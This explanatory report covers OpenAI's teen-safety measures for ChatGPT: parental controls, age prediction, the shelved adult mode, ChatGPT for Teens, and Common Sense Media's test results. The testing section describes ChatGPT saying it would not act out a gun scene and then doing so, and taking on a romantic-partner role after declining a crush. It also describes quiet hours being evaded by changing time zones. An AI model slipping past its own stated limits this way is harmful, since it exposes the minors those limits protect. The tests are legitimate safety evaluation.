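On 18 September, two days after the hearing, Hawley wrote to OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap demanding their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October. In the letter, published in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), he complained that safeguards and parental controls often seemed "either nonexistent or unworkable". OpenAI's copy went to Altman, and the company did not immediately comment, according to *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so it did not by itself legally require an answer. It is unclear what OpenAI handed over.

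The senators at the hearing were more interested in lawsuits than in age checks. Richard Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he was working on the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause. Blumenthal said families might need it because companies argue in court that a chatbot is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply, or that the First Amendment protects what it writes. Garcia said the court in her case had so far rejected the free-speech argument, but a federal law could settle some of these questions for every family. OpenAI had not mentioned legal liability in either post.

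Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act later that month. In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. That bill would turn Torney's main demands into law and go further than age prediction by requiring adults to prove their age. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

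Blumenthal told the hearing that the Senate had passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, and he blamed large technology companies for blocking it in the House of Representatives. In May 2026 the new version was still in the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised at a rally with parents on 12 May to move the bill forward and help get it signed into law by the end of the year. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since then.

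## What OpenAI delivered and how well it worked

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls for all ChatGPT users, meeting the only firm deadline it had set. The controls included the blackout hours, which it renamed "quiet hours". Parents could also switch off memory, voice mode and image generation, and keep their teenager's conversations out of model training. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's turned on a filter for sensitive content that only the parent could switch off.

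OpenAI said that when its software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time and may expose a teenager's private problems to strangers.

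OpenAI sends no alerts about teenagers without a linked parent, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 report by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's AI testing arm. The company therefore did not fulfill Altman's broader promise about contacting parents.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. It listed four signals: the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. A later help page also lists the general topics the user talks about. This means the system uses the content of conversations, which the September 2025 posts had left unclear. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gives each signal.

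The OpenAI help page describes what happens to an account that the software flags:

1. The software estimates that the owner may be under 18. This can happen to someone who has used the adult version for a long time, because the estimate can change.
2. ChatGPT applies the under-18 experience. The account stays open and shows no advertisements, but ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and extreme dieting.
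3. The owner receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. They can ignore both and keep using the stricter version.
4. An adult who wants the full version back goes through a check by Persona, which asks for a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both.
5. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI never receives either, only a date of birth or an estimated age. If the check confirms that the owner is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

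On some accounts, adults who dislike OpenAI analysing their habits can also avoid age prediction altogether by giving Persona, a third party, a selfie or an identity document. A selfie presumably produces another estimate of age, so a young-looking 19-year-old might still need an ID.

### How often the software gets ages wrong

Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version began complaining early. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described paying subscribers who resented having to prove their age. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how often.

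In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the software had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that this was the rate "at times" and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the software would classify about 12 million of them as adults.

The real number could be quite different. Teenagers who give their true age at sign-up get the stricter version whatever the software estimates. If half of them do so, and the 12% rate applies to the other half, there would be 6 million missed minors. The rate could also be higher among teenagers who lie, because the software uses the stated date of birth as a signal, and a false one makes them seem older. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI measured the 12% on teenagers who had lied or on those who had told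 the truth, which is unclear from the published accounts. OpenAI may also have improved the software since then.

A low error rate among adults would still affect millions of people. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 900 million of them are adults, an error rate of 1% would put 9 million adults in the under-18 experience, and a rate of 5% would put 45 million there. In that second case, if the software also correctly identified 88 million minors, about a third of the people it classified as under 18 would be adults.

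OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate for either error. The 12% figure is surprisingly high for a system that is supposed to treat doubtful cases as minors. Either the software wrongly rated many teenagers as very likely to be adults, or OpenAI required more evidence that a user was under 18 than its promise implied.

### Adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. Until then, a minor whom the system mistook for an adult got looser rules on subjects such as violence and fiction about suicide. With this change, the same mistake could also give a 14-year-old sexual conversations with a chatbot. That greater harm would justify a more cautious threshold for treating users as adults.

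OpenAI's council of well-being advisers objected unanimously when the company briefed them in January 2026, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal's report. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access to them. One adviser pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. Keegan describes the council as "furious" in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. OpenAI had already told the advisers it intended to go ahead.

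Errors in age prediction would endanger minors much less if OpenAI required everyone who wanted adult mode to show Persona an ID. If it relied on age prediction alone, millions of teenagers might get access.

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it in early March. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI had confirmed the hold. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

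Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT was still restricting erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. The mode appears to still be on hold in early December. Adults have therefore had the inconvenience of age prediction for most of a year without the main new freedom OpenAI planned to offer them.

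### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI named the under-18 experience ChatGPT for Teens and added more features. The teen version is the ordinary chatbot with different settings, instructions and filters, rather than a separate app or model.

Many of the new features are about schoolwork. Study mode, which already existed, guides a student through a problem with hints and questions. Parents could now set Study Hours, when new chats would start in study mode. OpenAI also promised to alert linked parents about eating disorders, and said that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

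Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls" (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). That is a higher standard than OpenAI set a year earlier, when it called parental controls the most reliable protection. It is also the right standard, because so many parents never set the controls up.

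### Common Sense Media's tests

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, just before the launch. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September and published the results on 7 October. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the protections worked.

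**Distress alerts.** Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations were explicit from the start and lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but none produced an alert.

In the institute's other crisis tests, which ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch each arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is.

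OpenAI replied that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). According to the institute's full report, OpenAI also said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this requirement to a help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

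OpenAI's objection is serious. The accounts that did produce alerts had a long history, but they had probably also been linked for much longer, so the test can't easily show which of the two made the difference. The accounts linked for more than three hours are better evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute did not say how many there were. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a crisis will get no alerts for the first few hours, and OpenAI did not warn parents of this on its help page until this autumn.

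Before testers sent the institute's 390 mental-health prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of them should be answered with a referral to a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

| What the response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
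| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. Most of the responses that missed a referral still told the teenager to talk to an adult, since only 6% of all responses left that out. But that advice may be of little use to a teenager who is afraid of the adults at home.

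It is less clear that ChatGPT got worse. The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, and on prompts about depression they fell from 63% to 3%. But the institute acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so ChatGPT for Teens may not be the cause. OpenAI told Axios that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). That total could have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT or asking about these subjects, so OpenAI would need to publish rates to answer the criticism.

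ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch, as OpenAI had promised. It also generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. This is probably the most important good result, given what the Raines allege. But the longest conversations in the alert test lasted an hour, and OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges.

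Other limits were easier to get past. ChatGPT said it would not act out a scene with a gun, then did. It declined a crush but answered as a romantic partner when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" Quiet hours worked unless the teenager changed the time zone on their device. The institute detected no difference between what ChatGPT wrote to 13-year-olds and what it wrote to 17-year-olds.

Robbie Torney, who had testified at the Senate hearing, said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

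**Teenagers with adult accounts.** The institute also registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and had testers use them as a young teenager might. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT's answers mentioned that age. One, quoted in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), included the line "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But none of the accounts moved to the under-18 experience, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

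OpenAI told Axios that the software deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction. It said that users meanwhile get added content protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. The test stopped after one week, so the accounts might have switched in the second week. It also makes sense not to rely on a single statement, because adults write "I'm 13" in jokes and stories.

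This is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September 2025 promise that when it was unsure it would "take the safer route and apply teen settings proactively". OpenAI clearly has incomplete information about an account that is a few days old and whose owner keeps saying they are 13. By January 2026 it was saying that it would "default to a safer experience", which could describe the weaker interim protections. A new user who enters an adult birth date can spend up to two weeks outside the under-18 experience, even if everything they write suggests that they are a child.

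Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that the institute has complete editorial independence. Money from OpenAI would be a reason to go easy on ChatGPT, which the institute plainly did not do. Money from OpenAI's competitors, however, could encourage it to be harsher. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors and made some corrections. It did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the same response.

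### Did any of the promises become binding?

On 27 October 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing its restructuring, OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. OpenAI made a set of commitments, and in return Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice announced its own statement of no objection the next day in *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

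The California agreement is binding, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute about it. But its only commitment specifically about teenagers is that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It does not mention age prediction, parental controls or distress alerts. OpenAI could probably drop any of them without breaking the agreement, as long as it took other measures to protect teenagers.

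Other parts of the agreement give California some continuing influence. Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit's safety committee can still halt a model's release. Bonta can therefore ask regularly how age prediction is working, but the agreement sets no accuracy standard for him to enforce.

On 31 August 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a California bill that would require companies to determine users' ages, undergo independent audits and connect young people in crisis with support. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presented the endorsement as building on Altman's commitments of the year before. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of child-safety bills that included restrictions on chatbots (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning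 teens from 'addictive' social media*). SB 1119 was probably among them. If so, OpenAI now has a legal duty in California to work out who is a minor, which is much stronger than a promise in a blog post. Independent audits could also produce the error rates that OpenAI has not published.

State attorneys general are also suing OpenAI over what it has told parents. The eight states that sued in October 2026 argue mainly that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and also that it collected children's data without taking proper steps to find out who was a child, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. Florida had brought a similar case in June. On 17 November Oregon sued for $2.035 billion, accusing the company of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded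 to the October suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

None of these suits appears to have produced a settlement or court order by early December 2026. A settlement could make specific promises enforceable, and the states reached one with Meta in August over similar claims. The suits also make it riskier for OpenAI to advertise protections that do not work as parents would expect, which is the institute's main complaint about ChatGPT for Teens.
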